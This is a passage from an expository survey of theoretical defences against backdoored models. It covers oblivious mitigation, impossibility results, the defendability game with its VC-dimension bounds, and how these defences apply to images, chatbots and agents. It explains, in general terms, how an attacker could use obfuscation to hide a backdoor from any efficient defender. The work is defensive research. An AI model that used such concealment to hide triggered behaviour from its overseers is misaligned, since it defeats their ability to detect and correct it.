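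The method discards pairs that would magnify errors too much. Each remaining pair has at most a 32 per cent chance of containing a bad answer, so the median is reliable. The method takes at most 640s queries, where the defender chooses s to make failure less likely. This limit does not depend on n. The method also needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch requires a number proportional to n.

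An improved version works with a supplied model whose typical error is about δ/n^(1/10). Ignoring constants, that is only half of δ when n is 1,000. This version assumes that the attacker did not cause the noise in the true labels, and it uses labelled examples to estimate and subtract any bias the supplier introduced. The answers may still vary, but their average is correct for every input.

The same idea works for polynomials. If the ground truth is close to a polynomial of degree d, the defender queries d + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through the answers. The number of queries is proportional to ds and again doesn't depend on n, while learning from scratch requires at least on the order of n^d examples. But errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d, which is 160,000 for 100 entries and degree 2, ignoring constant factors.

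### Why some structure is unavoidable

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove two limits on methods that only query the supplied model. Both concern the resources a defence needs, because a defender with enough labelled data can always ignore the supplied model and train a new one.

First, no method can work for every distribution of inputs and also use far fewer resources than learning from scratch. Suppose the supplied model is correct on every input. Cleaning it then means learning the ground truth with the help of an oracle that is always right. A 2009 theorem by Feldman shows that such an oracle hardly helps if the method must work for every distribution. This is because a learner can collect a moderately large random sample, treat it as the entire population, and answer the method's queries from it.

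Second, evenly spread inputs are not enough. Suppose a separate coin toss decided the correct label of each input. Knowing some labels then does not help predict the others, so a query is no more useful than another random example. A learner without the supplied model can match a method that uses k examples and q queries by collecting about 2(k + q) examples.

Both results leave open the possibility that a defender who can read the model's weights could do better.

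### A game with a random trigger

In Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, the defender does have the complete model. The goal is to flag a triggered input when it arrives, and the paper defines success through a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class F.
2. Chance draws one input x* from that distribution. This input is the trigger.
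3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f at x* but can differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was which. For the same reason, the attacker must choose f before learning x*. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that gives an unusual answer at x* and then remove that answer, so that the "backdoored" function looked like the normal one.

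In this defence, the defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect model f*, and uses a learning algorithm to predict what label the incoming input should have. If f* gives a different label, the defender flags the input. The defender doesn't need correct labels for the random inputs, because f* agrees with f on almost all of them.

How well this works depends on the class's VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of labels. For example, rules that approve every loan below some limit have a VC dimension of 1, because they can approve or refuse any single amount but cannot refuse a small loan and approve a larger one. Straight-line boundaries in a plane have a VC dimension of 3.

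An algorithm from 1994 predicts a new label from m − 1 examples with an error rate of at most VC/m. More examples make the prediction more accurate, but they also raise the chance that the attacker has altered one of them. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and ε is 1 in 100,000. With m = 12,500, the prediction itself fails at most 0.08 per cent of the time, but up to 12.5 per cent of the samples contain an altered example. Christiano and colleagues therefore repeat the prediction with new samples and take a majority vote. Enough repetitions make the altered examples harmless and reduce the overall error to about 0.2 per cent.

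They prove that the best achievable error is proportional to VC × ε, up to the 50 per cent that guessing gives. The defender can therefore win reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. Otherwise the attacker can take a set of inputs on which every combination of labels is possible and reverse the label of one input. The defender then cannot infer the original label from the others.

### When the defender has limited time

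This theorem puts no limit on the defender's computing time. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender limited to polynomial time can still defend any class that is efficient to learn from random examples. The reverse is not true, so defence can be easier than learning.

Small decision trees illustrate the difference. If inputs are evenly spread, each yes-or-no question halves them, so only about one in a million reaches an answer behind 20 questions. A rare exception therefore usually has to sit at the end of a long path, and a defender can treat an unusually long path as a warning. This defence takes only as long as running the tree once.

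Polynomial-size circuits, at the other extreme, can represent essentially any efficient computation. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for this class. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient method can tell apart two that behave the same. An attacker can use it to hide the altered answer even from a defender who reads the entire model.

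Kaneko's later argument about poisoned language models also relies on learning, but there the defender learns to recognise the trigger. In the game, the defender learns the original function and doesn't need to know the trigger.

### Who chooses the input?

In oblivious mitigation, the attacker chooses the suspect input but not the distribution or the ground truth. In the defendability game, the attacker chooses the distribution and the original function, and the input is drawn at random. In the tax authority's problem, a supplier who favours particular people has chosen the inputs, so the theorem about random triggers does not apply. Oblivious mitigation would cover those filings only if the rule for detecting fraud had the right structure.

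| Defence | What replaces distance | Who chooses the triggered input | What the defender must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition voting and bagging | A limit on the number of poisoned examples | The attacker | The data and control of training |
| TextGuard | A limit on the number of trigger words | The attacker | The data and control of training |
| Oblivious mitigation | Structure in the ground truth | The attacker | Query access and sometimes labelled examples |
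| Defendability | A simple class of functions | Chance | The complete model and random inputs |

For images, the assumption behind voting is realistic whenever the defender trains the classifier from scratch. Some of Saxena and colleagues' joint certificates share this assumption. The other two assumptions fit images badly. Photographs are not evenly spread over the space of possible pictures, and whether one shows a cat is neither a linear function nor a low-degree polynomial of its pixels. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so a network with a billion weights is defendable only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion. Many hidden backdoors could be that rare, but the known defence would then have to relearn the network's function, and it is not guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

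Voting also suits text classifiers that a defender trains on collected examples, but is less suitable for chatbots. Although training 50 models on separate parts of the data need not take much more compute than training one on all of it, each would learn from a fiftieth of the text, every answer would require running all 50, and free-text answers are hard to combine by voting. Most builders also start from someone else's pre-trained model, which the certificate does not cover.

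For agents, a defender who trains on recorded episodes could divide the episodes among several policies and let them vote on each action. This could work whether the trigger is a patch or an opponent's moves, as long as the attacker tampered with few enough episodes. An agent that learns in a simulator gets all its experience from one source, so a hidden flaw like the one Rathbun and colleagues describe would affect every policy. The structural assumption comes closest to holding for simple controllers, such as one that balances a pole with a force proportional to its tilt and speed. But a well-balanced pole is nearly always close to upright, so its states are far from evenly spread. The defendability game doesn't help with unfamiliar states either, because it draws the trigger from the ordinary distribution of inputs, and an attacker can choose a state that never occurs there.
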